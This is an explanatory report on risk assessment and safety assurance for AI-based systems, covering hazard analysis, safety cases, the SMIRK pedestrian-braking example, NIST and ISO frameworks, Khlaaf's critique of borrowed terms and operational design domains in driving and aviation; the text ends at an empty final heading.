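# Risk Assessment and Safety Assurance of AI-Based Systems in Safety-Critical Domains

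## Hazards, risk and safety cases, and why machine learning strains them

Safety assurance is the engineering work of showing that a system that could injure or kill people is safe enough for a stated use. Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices do this work, as do operators of industrial plant, usually under a regulator's oversight. Their methods were developed for machinery, electronics and conventional software, but now must also cover systems with learned components, such as the software that detects pedestrians in a car's camera image. A learned component's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote, and the older methods fit it badly. The reasons are easier to follow once some terms are defined, because safety engineers use several everyday words in a narrower sense than most people do.

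### The vocabulary

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for drafters of safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. Risk combines the severity of that harm with its likelihood. People often confuse the two. A wet marble staircase is a hazard, and the risk depends on how many people use it, whether they can grab a handrail and how badly they would fall. Roping the staircase off leaves the hazard in place but reduces the risk to almost nothing. *Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), makes the same point about physical barriers.

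ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Tolerable risk is the level of risk people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Something can therefore be safe and still carry some risk. Because the word "safety" can be misread as a promise of no risk, the guide recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet". The risk that remains after all the safety measures are in place is called residual risk.

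A system requirement states what a system must do, while a safety requirement limits the harm it may cause. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives an example of each for automated driving. The system requirement is that the vehicle shall get into the correct lane for its next turn. A vehicle could meet this requirement every time and still cause frequent crashes. The safety requirement is that the vehicle shall not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, slow or swerve at more than two metres per second squared.

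Failures can also be divided into random and systematic ones, a distinction that matters a good deal for machine learning. A light bulb burning out is a random failure. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, quote the definition from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems: a failure that occurs at a random time and results from hardware degradation. An alarm clock whose maker forgot about daylight saving time has a systematic failure. Every clock of that model will make its owner late on the same morning, so exchanging one for another doesn't help. The *systematic failure* entry (2014) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, describes such a failure as having a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like. Engineers can count random failures and predict their rate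 with reasonable accuracy. They cannot do this for systematic failures, according to a note in IEC 61508 reproduced in the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*.

The FAA (2015), the US aviation regulator, warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after 248 days of continuous running. At that point a software counter in the generator control units overflowed, and the units went into failsafe mode together. A signed 32-bit counter that counts hundredths of a second lasts about 248 days. Redundancy gave no protection because every unit contained the same counter. The first remedy was to switch the power off at intervals. The lasting remedy, set out in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), was new software.

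A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". For example, a letter explaining why an electrician's repairs make the wiring safe for a family with two ovens and a hot tub, with the receipts attached as evidence, is closer to a safety case than the receipts alone. The practice developed in response to disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, and has since spread to rail, cars, aviation, medicine and defence.

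### From a hazard to an argument

A basic guide to IEC 61508 (IEC, 2004) uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. An operator has to lift the cover to clean the blade, and the hazard is an exposed blade that is still turning. Analysts decide how dependable the protection must be by considering how much risk people will tolerate, whether the injury could be a bruise or an amputated hand, and whether the operator lifts the cover many times a day or less than once a month. They can then write a safety requirement precise enough to test: when the cover rises 5 millimetres or more, the system shall cut the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. They also assign the requirement an integrity level, here the second of four grades of rigour.

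Designers build a switch, a circuit and a brake to meet the requirement. They then gather evidence, which might include timings of the blade, wear data for the switch and a review of the wiring, and make an argument that links the evidence to the requirement and the requirement to the hazard of the exposed blade. ISO/IEC says that before doing any of this, designers should remove the hazard by changing the design if they can, since guards can fail and users may not follow instructions.

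Each step in this chain is short enough to inspect. Anyone can ask how the analysts arrived at the one-second limit or trace the switch to the requirement it serves.

### A braking system trained on examples

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a pedestrian emergency-braking system called SMIRK, together with a complete safety case for its learned component. SMIRK senses the road through a radar and one forward-facing camera. When the radar picks up an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a trained detector checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, further checks reject images unlike the training data and physically impossible detections. If the detection passes, SMIRK brakes at full power. It does not steer, and a human driver remains responsible for driving throughout, so it is a Level 1 (driver assistance) system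 on SAE's scale of driving automation. The designers restricted it to rural roads in ideal conditions. It exists only in a simulator, and they warn that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

SMIRK contains both conventional and learned software. A reviewer can find the code that programmers wrote for the four-second rule, follow it back to the requirement and check it against the car's braking distances, as the team did. Engineers call this traceability. The pedestrian detector has no such code to trace. Its developers chose a type of neural network, a collection of labelled images and a measure of error. A training procedure, not a programmer, then set a very large number of numerical weights by adjusting them gradually to reduce the error. A reviewer cannot identify a weight that represents a leg or a coat.

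Khlaaf points out that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. A reviewer could read every line of the training program, find no mistake, and still not know what the detector will do with a pedestrian under an umbrella. People can trace what the model learned only indirectly, through which images went in, how they were labeled and how the training ran. Khlaaf therefore wants formal methods to cover the lineage of the data as well as the system's design.

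### The 4+1 principles and their gaps

*The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) condensed the software standards for aircraft, railways, cars and industry into "4+1" principles: four principles and one that applies across them all. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) examines where assurance of AI-based systems falls short of conventional assurance. Machine learning creates a different assurance gap for each of the 4+1 principles.

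**Principle 1: safety requirements must address what the software contributes to hazards.** Infusion pumps had a fault called key bounce, in which the software read one keystroke as several, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour could start a flow of 100. A useful safety requirement should address that specific failure rather than demand correct software in general. With machine learning, incomplete specification seems unavoidable, because developers use it for tasks they cannot spell out. Nobody can define in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, for example. SMIRK's top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues then limited the detector to upright people, so it is not designed to detect a person lying in the road. They recorded that exclusion, but the choice of training images may have introduced others that nobody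 knows about.

**Principle 2 is that engineers must preserve the intent of a requirement as they break it into detail.** Airbus wanted the A320 to deploy its spoilers and thrust reversers only on the ground. In simplified form, the software allowed the spoilers if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels turned faster than 72 knots. It allowed the reversers only under the weight condition. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw banked to the right for an expected crosswind, but the wind was a tailwind. Only one gear carried weight, and its wheel slid over the wet runway without spinning up, so neither condition was met, even though the aircraft was on the ground. The software worked as specified, but the aircraft hit an embankment and two of the 70 people aboard died.

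Investigators could at least compare those numbers with the original intent and see the mismatch. That comparison is harder with a learned component, because developers judge a model by metrics such as accuracy, and there is no obvious way to translate a safety requirement into such a metric. SMIRK's team translated "if and only if" into several targets, including 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres. They took the 93% from a worked example in AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning, and then confirmed by experiment that SMIRK could work with it. Their stated reasons for the target do not include a tolerable number of collisions. The percentage also does not show how dangerous the errors are. If all the errors are misses, seven wrong images in a hundred could mean that the detector loses each pedestrian for a fraction of a second, which hardly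 matters, or that it misses one pedestrian in fourteen entirely.

**Principle 3: the software must satisfy its safety requirements.** NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because a software error shut down the descent engines too early, and testers had not adequately tried brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. Conventional developers can combine tests with expert review and mathematical proof. They can also choose their tests well, because they can see in the code where behaviour changes. For example, they would test the Airbus rule at 71, 72 and 73 knots. Testers cannot read such boundaries off a neural network, and Khlaaf notes that many of the usual techniques, including static analysis and formal verification, do not carry over. Developers therefore rely on statistics, running the model on a sample of images and reporting how often it is right.

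A detector with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same image, so its mistakes are systematic failures, like that of the 787's counter, rather than random ones, like those of light bulbs. Every car with that detector shares them. The measured error rate depends on the mixture of easy and hard images in the sample, so adding more images with umbrellas may change the rate even though the detector is the same. This is a good reason to agree with Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that testing alone is insufficient for assurance.

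**Principle 4: developers must identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.** This covers dangers that the design introduces and the requirements did not anticipate. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth gave its crew false warnings, and its autopilot issued dangerous commands. One accelerometer had failed about four years earlier, and the software had switched to a backup. After a restart, however, the software no longer registered the first unit as faulty, so when the backup also failed, it used the first unit again. Engineers who find such a flaw can correct the design and confirm the fix. Developers of a learned component know in advance that some errors will remain (a 93% target allows for them), and they cannot directly repair individual errors in the model. Retraining it on more examples of a failure may fix that error but make the model worse elsewhere. Other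 parts of the system therefore have to catch the model's errors, and SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images is one attempt to do this.

Under Principle 4+1, confidence in software must match its contribution to risk. If the 777's primary flight computer fails, the crew could lose control and have no backup, so it needed the highest level of assurance, with triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, an independent hard-wired system backs up the computerised one that protects the reactor, so the engineers could accept less confidence in the software. Assessors want more proofs and line-by-line review for riskier functions, but developers of learned components mostly cannot supply this evidence. Confidence in these components therefore ends up weaker than in conventional software doing a comparable job. One option is to add an independent backup,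 as at Sizewell, so that the learned component carries less of the risk. SMIRK's driver partly fills this role, since a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the detector misses.

Specialists disagree about how much of the older discipline still applies to machine learning. *The Safety of Autonomy* holds that established principles, such as the search for single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems, though existing methods need additions or revision. Khlaaf is more doubtful, and argues that even rigorous use of the recommended techniques will not adequately eliminate failures when behaviour comes from training. Both sides keep the hazards, the requirements and the safety argument, so the open question is how much the techniques for examining models can achieve. Burton and colleagues suggest causal models of the system and its surroundings, which would let engineers judge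 more rigorously whether a set of safety requirements is complete. They still expect some uncertainty to remain, and want developers to revisit the safety argument repeatedly and be open about how strong or weak its claims are.

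## What general AI risk frameworks produce and what a hazard analysis needs

Safety engineers start from a hazard, such as a blade that is still turning under a raised cover, whereas general AI risk frameworks start from the organisation. These frameworks are meant for anyone who builds or uses AI, whether to screen job applicants or to stop cars, so they deal mainly with how to manage the work: who is responsible, what to consider, what to measure and what to document. A company can follow one conscientiously and still not know in which situations its product could kill someone.

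### The NIST framework, applied to SMIRK

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as "non-sector-specific" and lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. Such a system is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

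NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which are divided into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, for example that the organisation has decided and documented how much risk it will tolerate. Organisations may choose among them, as they are not a checklist.

Suppose a carmaker wanted to turn SMIRK into a product and worked through all 72. Under Govern, it would write policies, train staff, make executives responsible for risk decisions, keep an inventory of its AI systems and plan how to retire them. Under Map, the team would describe SMIRK's purpose, users and setting, the limits of its knowledge and the driver's role in overseeing it. They would also record the likelihood and size of each impact, drawing on past uses, incident reports and outside feedback. Managers could then make an initial decision on whether to proceed.

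Under Measure, testers would choose metrics, test SMIRK in conditions like those it will meet on the road, and evaluate it for the trustworthiness characteristics. Under Manage, the company would rank the risks and decide whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It would also document the residual risk, make sure somebody could switch SMIRK off if it malfunctioned, and keep monitoring the system after sale. The company would end up with a thick file of policies, job descriptions, test results, ranked risks and incident plans.

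Only one subcategory of the framework, Measure 2.6, calls for a demonstration that the system is safe: the residual risk must stay within the organisation's tolerance, and the system must be able to fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. The framework does not include a method for finding the dangers that the demonstration must cover. It also sets no limit on risk, which NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) leaves to the organisation, its sector and the law. A carmaker could satisfy the wording of the subcategory on likelihood and magnitude with either a two-hundred-page hazard analysis or the single line "may fail to detect a pedestrian: unlikely, severe".

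NIST's advice on priorities seems to focus mainly on personal data. It suggests a higher initial priority for systems that learn from sensitive data or whose outputs affect people, and a lower one for systems that interact only with other computer systems and learn from non-sensitive data, "for example, data collected from the physical environment". SMIRK's pedestrian detector largely fits the low-priority description, since it processes images of roads and passes its results to other software. But SMIRK as a whole clearly belongs in the high-priority group. NIST does warn that systems with no human users can still have safety implications downstream. A careful team would therefore set the right priority, but only if it considered the car as well as the component.

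### The two ISO/IEC standards

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. The organisation assesses its AI risks and the effects of its systems on people and society. It then chooses controls and explains, in a "statement of applicability", why it included or left out each control in the standard's annex. It also audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation's management system meets the standard, but this certificate doesn't establish that SMIRK brakes safely.

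ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to AI. It is guidance and does not lead to a certificate. Users identify, analyse, evaluate and treat their risks, using lists of common objectives and sources of AI risk as prompts. They produce a risk register and a treatment plan, and the quality of the register depends on how thoroughly they search for risks. Both standards are voluntary, unlike the EU's AI Act.

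### The same system in a hazard analysis

Hazard analysts would begin with the ways SMIRK could get people hurt. For example, if SMIRK brakes at full power on a rural road with a van close behind, the van may hit the car. The analysts would then look for causes. SMIRK might have misclassified a road sign as a pedestrian. The collision could also happen when SMIRK works as its designers intended and brakes for a real pedestrian.

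Khlaaf's template gives each hazard one row, where the analyst enters the hazard's source, a description, the event that triggers it, its potential effects and a risk index. The index combines four grades of severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), with five grades of frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data does not properly represent some groups. The trigger is using the classifier on a patient with non-white skin, the effect is a higher chance of a missed cancer, and the index is 2B (critical and probable). The analyst then adds mitigations, which become safety requirements, and recalculates the index, repeating these steps until no undesirable risk remains.

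SMIRK's row for rear-end collisions might have a severity of 1, because people could die, and lead to two safety requirements. One would limit how often SMIRK may brake without cause over a given distance. The other would address justified braking, perhaps by making the brake lights flash rapidly to warn the driver behind. Testers could check both, but they would need a much more specific version of the example system requirement in NIST's Map function, "the system shall respect the privacy of its users".

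The table compares what the carmaker would hold after each exercise, assuming that it had done no hazard analysis as part of the first.

| | After the NIST functions | After a hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong | A list of impacts, as detailed as the team chose to make it | Full-power braking with a vehicle close behind, with its possible causes |
| How bad it would be | A magnitude, on a scale of the company's choosing | Severity 1: death or permanent total disability |
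| How likely it is | An estimate from past uses, incident reports and feedback | A frequency grade for this particular event |
| What engineers must build | Goals and metrics for each trustworthiness characteristic | A cap on needless braking and a warning to the driver behind |
| Who is responsible afterwards | Named roles, monitoring, an incident plan and a way to switch the system off | Often nothing, unless a mitigation happens to cover it |

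Both general risk frameworks and hazard analyses are weak on likelihood. Khlaaf puts methods for determining it outside the scope of her paper and calls the probability of failure in AI-based systems an open problem. But the hazard analysts have identified the specific event whose probability is missing, so testers know what to count. A carmaker could not work that out from a general estimate that SMIRK is "unlikely" to fail.

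### Khlaaf's objections

The security company Trail of Bits published Khlaaf's paper in March 2023, about six weeks after the NIST framework came out, and she posted it to arXiv in June 2026. She does not discuss the framework. She argues that people working on AI have borrowed terms from safety and security engineering without the procedures that give those terms their meaning, and that this can create a false sense of safety.

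Khlaaf separates risk management from risk assessment. Risk management is a continuous process that helps an organisation handle all its risks, and she gives a draft of ISO/IEC 42001 as an example. Risk assessment is one component of risk management, a systematic method for identifying, evaluating and reporting the risks of a system. The carmaker's file could be so thick and still leave out the van because the company would have a risk management process with little risk assessment in it.

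**Alignment and safety.** Khlaaf's longest argument about terms concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values and goals. It builds on her distinction between system requirements and safety requirements:

1. Human values are among the things people want from a system, so "the system shall align with human values" is a system requirement.
2. A system can meet its system requirements and still cause harm.
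3. Showing that a system is aligned therefore does not show that it is safe.

When SMIRK made its justified stop in front of the van, for example, the system did what its designers intended, and somebody got hurt as a result. Khlaaf adds that developers who treat the two ideas as one can neglect safety while believing they have dealt with it.

Many alignment researchers would reject the first step, because they define their aim more broadly than doing what the designer asked. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Khlaaf cites as an example of defining safety too narrowly, includes a section on negative side effects. Its example is a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room as instructed, which closely resembles the case of the van. The definition of alignment that Khlaaf quotes also refers to human values in general, which for most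 people include not being injured by a van.

I would not expect the wider definition to settle the matter, because her practical point doesn't depend on the narrow one.

A developer who defines alignment to include every possible victim's interests still has to find the conditions that could harm them, such as vans following cars closely on rural roads.

**Red teaming and vulnerability scores.** Safety engineers try to prevent a system from harming the world around it, while security engineers protect the system itself, usually from attackers. Khlaaf argues that security methods are often poorly suited to safety work. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers use "red teaming" to mean prompting a language model until it produces something harmful, then updating the model. Khlaaf thinks "boundary or stress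 testing" would probably be a better name, since the testers are looking for unusual inputs that make the model fail.

Khlaaf has a similar objection to scoring schemes such as DREAD, which security teams use to rank threats and which some people have proposed for ranking AI harms. One DREAD score rates how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian because of an umbrella, there is no attacker, so that score doesn't apply. Khlaaf also cites literature that finds such scores subjective, and she says they rate individual vulnerabilities rather than problems with the design as a whole.

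She wants to keep security methods. Somebody could stand a cardboard figure beside the road to make SMIRK brake, and safety analysts should treat that threat as one more hazard. Her point about names is less serious than her point about scores, because prompting a model until it fails can uncover dangers whatever people call it. The problem is when a developer presents "we red-teamed it" as evidence of safety without saying which hazards the testers were looking for or how much of the intended use they covered.

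**Lists of harms.** Researchers have catalogued the harms that AI models can cause. Khlaaf objects that these catalogues do not show which harms apply to a particular system, what would follow from them, how probable they are or how to look for them. An entry such as "physical injury", for example, would not help a SMIRK engineer think of the van. She makes much the same criticism of a hazard analysis framework for code-writing models that she and four colleagues published in 2022, because she now considers its list of hazard sources too general. She proposes tying each assessment to a stated use and its operating conditions. She also objects to applying FMEA, a technique for analysing failures of hardware parts, to AI models.

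### Can sectors fill the gap?

The general frameworks are meant to be used alongside other methods. NIST says that its framework should augment existing risk practices, and tells organisations to follow the criteria their sector or profession has already established. A carmaker would therefore do an automotive hazard analysis and use the results in the framework's Map and Measure functions. This is a fair answer to the criticism that the framework is not a hazard analysis, but it is weaker where a sector has no established criteria. NIST then asks the organisation to define a reasonable risk tolerance itself, even though it may profit from the release. NIST also accepts that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people cannot settle how much risk to tolerate.

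NIST has started some of the adaptation itself. On 7 April 2026 it issued a concept note for a profile that would tailor the framework to critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, say the profile will address needs such as deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation, fail-safe operation and rigorous testing. Their examples include robots and vehicles with several kinds of sensor, redundant safety systems and fail-safe controllers. These features are sensible, but engineers need to know a system's hazards before they can tell which features it requires, and the note does not mention hazard analysis. NIST does ask in the note which standards the profile should align with, and these could include the sector standards that already require hazard analysis. On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invites infrastructure operators and their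 suppliers to join a group that will give feedback.

Evaluation is moving in the same direction. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released in draft in August, is based on the observation that requirements and evaluation methods vary between applications. Organisations can use its four stages to build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

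The main framework is also changing. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment, renamed the SI Risk Management Framework. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST has been adopting in its communications since an executive order of 29 September 2026, so the new name does not indicate that the framework now covers only more powerful systems. The draft keeps the four functions Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

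A stronger argument for the general frameworks is that they cover matters hazard analysts often leave out, such as privacy and fairness. For SMIRK, fairness partly concerns which pedestrians are more likely to be hit. The detector's restriction to upright people may exclude wheelchair users, and it could perform poorly on children despite a good average score. Evaluating SMIRK for bias, as NIST recommends in Measure 2.11, might reveal these problems, which a team could miss if its hazard table just said "pedestrian".

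Khlaaf's template suggests that the omission comes from hazard analysts' habits rather than a limit of the method. The template has a column for protected characteristics such as race and disability, and one of her sample hazards is the mental distress of people who label hateful training material. The framework's coverage may also shrink. NIST reports that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That would affect the subcategories on workforce diversity, though it might not affect the one on biased systems.

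### Why assessors underrate risks

Even a well-designed assessment depends on the people who fill it in. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) argues that AI risk assessments miss risks because they usually ask people to rate likelihood and impact by judgement. Assessors tend to be optimistic, to stick close to the first estimate they hear and to give too much weight to incidents they remember easily. They also have reasons to keep ratings low, since a high one can delay a release or require spending on controls. Technical teams then have to pass the results to executives, who often cannot evaluate them.

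This explanation is plausible, but the paper is a conceptual proposal. Murphy and Matthews draw on earlier research into psychology and organisations and on well-known failures, such as the house-pricing algorithm that cost Zillow $304 million. They did not examine the risk assessments behind those failures, so they cannot show that subjective scoring was the cause.

Their proposed remedy is to replace broad judgements with 64 factors that people can observe or document, in seven categories such as data, security and third-party risks. Instead of guessing how likely a biased outcome is, for example, assessors check whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the application is new and how often similar incidents have happened. As a rule of thumb, each rating starts at 1 and rises by one for every relevant factor, up to 5. A system with many users and very sensitive, very valuable data would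 thus score at least 4 for the impact of a data leak. The final score is:

Risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

The formula would be a poor guide to safety. If assessors give the controls the maximum score, the bracket becomes zero and so does the calculated risk, even for a system that could kill people. In safety engineering, some residual risk always remains. The formula can also count the same protection twice, because Murphy and Matthews say that robust controls may already have lowered the likelihood. Adding up factors can also understate the impact. The possibility that a pedestrian could die is enough to make SMIRK's impact severe, but a single factor raises the rating only from 1 to 2. Murphy and Matthews allow assessors to adjust the ratings, and they say that the framework still needs testing in real organisations.

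Hazard analysts could borrow the idea of asking for observable facts, which is more useful than the arithmetic. They too grade severity and frequency by judgement, often with a release date approaching. A SMIRK analyst grading how often the car will brake with a van close behind could first find out how closely drivers follow one another on the roads where SMIRK will operate.

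## Defining where and how the system may be used

To find out how closely a van might follow SMIRK, the analyst first has to know the roads, times of day and weather SMIRK is meant for. Engineers define these in advance in an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. The practice began in automated driving, and developers of trains, ships and aircraft have since adapted it.

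Suppose a pedestrian detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and one in 20 at night. Its overall miss rate depends on how often the car meets each condition:

P(miss) = Σ P(miss | condition) × P(condition)

Without an operational design domain (ODD), the detector has no single miss rate to use in a risk assessment, because the rate depends on what share of pedestrians appear at night. The detector misses about 6 in 1,000 pedestrians if one in ten appears at night, and about 26 in 1,000 if half do. An ODD that excludes the night lowers the rate to 1 in 1,000, provided that people keep to it.

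Khlaaf makes the same point with an example from aviation. Authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. She argues that most assessments of AI systems audit a model's general properties without considering the conditions in which people will use it.

### Writing an ODD

ISO 34503 (2023), the international standard for describing operational design domains (ODDs) in automated driving, sorts conditions into scenery (fixed things such as roads), environment (weather and radio connections), and dynamic elements (whatever moves, including the vehicle itself). Each row of an ODD table gives an attribute, a value or range, and a qualifier that includes or excludes it.

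Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, adopt this format and explain how to read it. The system must work under each included condition in combination with every other included condition. Nobody may operate it under an excluded condition. Readers assume that an attribute missing from the table has no effect on the system, and the developers must later check that assumption.

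Software can process such a table easily. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and toolmakers that sets data formats, has developed OpenODD, a machine-readable language for writing ODDs. If the ODD and the test scenarios are both machine-readable, a program can check which scenarios fall inside the ODD.

Borg and colleagues based SMIRK's ODD on an older list of attributes from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. They deliberately kept it minimal so that they could finish a complete safety case. Here is their published summary, rearranged into the ISO format:

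| Group | Attribute | Qualifier | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road | Include | Single-lane asphalt, clear lane markings, gravel shoulder |
| Scenery | Surroundings | Include | Rural, open green fields |
| Environment | Light and weather | Include | Clear daytime weather, sun overhead |
| Environment | Dirt on the sensors | Exclude | Any |
| Dynamic elements | SMIRK's car | Include | Up to 70 km/h, headlights off |
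| Dynamic elements | Pedestrians | Include | None or one, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h |
| Dynamic elements | Other traffic | Exclude | Any |
| All groups | Other objects | Exclude | Any |

SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) excludes other traffic, so the carmaker could remove rear-end collisions from its hazard analysis, even though a van could still hit the car from behind on a real country road. The *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023), from the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, therefore asks for a second description, the target operating domain. The ODD records what the designers intended, while the target operating domain records the actual place of use, down to the specific routes. A carmaker that compared the two for SMIRK would find the missing traffic, and would have to either extend the ODD and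 deal with the hazard or keep SMIRK off any road with traffic.

Even this short table contains a contradiction. It excludes all objects other than a pedestrian, but Borg and colleagues say that boxes, cones and similar shapes can still appear in the ODD and that SMIRK should ignore them. The summary also omits bends, hills and asphalt still wet from the night before. Their full specification is much longer, but one still has to ask whether its omissions are harmless.

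### Khlaaf's categories for AI in general

Road surfaces and sunlight are no help in describing the use of a chatbot or a skin cancer classifier. Khlaaf proposes an ODD for AI systems of any kind, with five categories:

- **Application or domain:** the field of use, such as human health, law or transport.
- **Users and agents:** everyone with a role, including end users, the people a model makes decisions about, the owners of the data, and humans who oversee or correct the model.
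- **Vector:** the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as a sensor, the training data, the source code or the user interface.
- **Protected characteristics:** age, disability, race, sex and others.
- **Assets:** what the organisation could lose or damage, including data, equipment, money and staff.

Assessors begin by choosing an application and a level of detail, for example the product specification or the code. They then go through every category and subcategory, including those that do not look risky, and ask what hazards could arise from their interaction. Khlaaf's hazard template has a field for each category, and she fills in three rows:

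| | Skin cancer classifier | Self-driving car | Data labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Training data does not properly represent some groups | A "not a number" value reaches the speed limit in the planning software | A worker must read material promoting hate crimes against people of their gender identity |
| Application | Human health | Automotive and transport | Marketing and advertising |
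| Agent | End user | Model user | Human who corrects the model |
| Vector | Training data | Source code | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race | None | Gender identity |
| Asset | Data | Components of the AI system | Staff |
| Possible effect | A missed cancer | Uncontrolled acceleration | Mental distress or long-term illness |

"Not a number" is the value a computer produces when a calculation has no valid result, such as zero divided by zero. In Khlaaf's example, the cause is a calculation with too little precision. The labeller's row is unusual for a hazard analysis because the harm happens before anybody uses the product.

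For SMIRK, an assessor who considered sex together with the training data and the people the model is applied to would check the simulator's catalogue of human figures, where all the children are boys and all the road workers are men. The SMIRK team recorded this limit themselves, but a less careful team might miss it without being prompted to check.

However, Khlaaf's scheme is weak as a description of operating conditions. An automotive ODD has a boundary, so an engineer can say that 60 km/h is inside it and 80 km/h is outside. Khlaaf's categories mostly describe where a hazard could come from and who or what it could affect. They have no ranges and no column for including or excluding a condition, and the row for the self-driving car doesn't specify the roads or speeds at which it may drive. She encourages organisations to add categories from their own field, but a carmaker would need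 to add nearly everything in SMIRK's table. Her scheme is more useful as a set of prompts for finding hazards.

The number of prompts is also a problem. At the top level, Khlaaf lists eight kinds of agent, six vectors, 19 protected characteristics and seven assets, which makes 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations even for a single application. She gives no rule for deciding which combinations deserve the most attention, and her three example rows do not fully assess any one system.

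### A separate ODD for the learned component

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to describe the operating conditions twice, once for the whole system and once for its learned component. EASA calls the system's description an "operational domain" and uses "ODD" only for the component's. The ODD needs more detail because developers use it to decide what training data to collect and to check whether the data is complete.

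Werner and colleagues worked through both levels for PYCASX, a research system that warns pilots of an imminent mid-air collision and advises them how to avoid it. Systems like this look up their advice in precalculated tables, which are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers. PYCASX uses neural networks to compress the tables, with one component for vertical manoeuvres and another for horizontal ones. The system as a whole is intended for airspace between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, where both aircraft broadcast their GPS positions.

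To write the vertical component's ODD, the team went through the system's attributes and kept those that matter to that component. Latitude and longitude dropped out, since it has to resolve a conflict wherever the aircraft are. The team then asked whether the component perceives any attribute differently from the system as a whole. Only altitude had to be restated, because the component works with the difference in height between the two aircraft and not with their absolute altitudes. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute, and the component looks 60 seconds ahead. The largest height difference from which they could still collide is therefore:

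(5,000 + 5,000) feet per minute × 1 minute = 10,000 feet

Finally, the team considered sensor errors, drew a diagram of an encounter to look for missing attributes, and checked an existing dataset. From the diagram, they added one attribute, the pilot's reaction time, which brought the total to 16.

A similar translation for SMIRK would convert distance into size in the image. Based on its camera's published dimensions, an adult is about 160 pixels tall at 10 metres but only about 20 pixels at 80 metres. A component's ODD can also be wider than the system's, because training on more varied data may make the model more stable. SMIRK's data requirements include pedestrians up to 100 metres away, although its accuracy target only covers those within 80 metres.

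Werner and colleagues compare their ODD with an earlier one for the same task from a research consortium called MLEAP. The earlier ODD has six attributes, while their table for the horizontal component has 18 (their discussion says 16). Some of the extra detail matters, because the MLEAP version does not specify the type of aircraft, so developers could train the component on helicopters and still comply with that ODD.

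But a longer ODD is not necessarily more realistic. The new version sets the pilot's reaction time to zero seconds, following earlier research, and assumes no GPS error. Read literally, the zero reaction time excludes every flight with a human pilot. EASA also wants the statistical distribution of each attribute, which the team left blank for everything except constants until developers collect the data. The team judged that its method fully met eight of the 11 EASA requirements it had selected and partly met the other three. This is evidence that the method produces most of the required documents, but not that a component built from the longer ODD would prevent more collisions.

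### What a list of conditions leaves out

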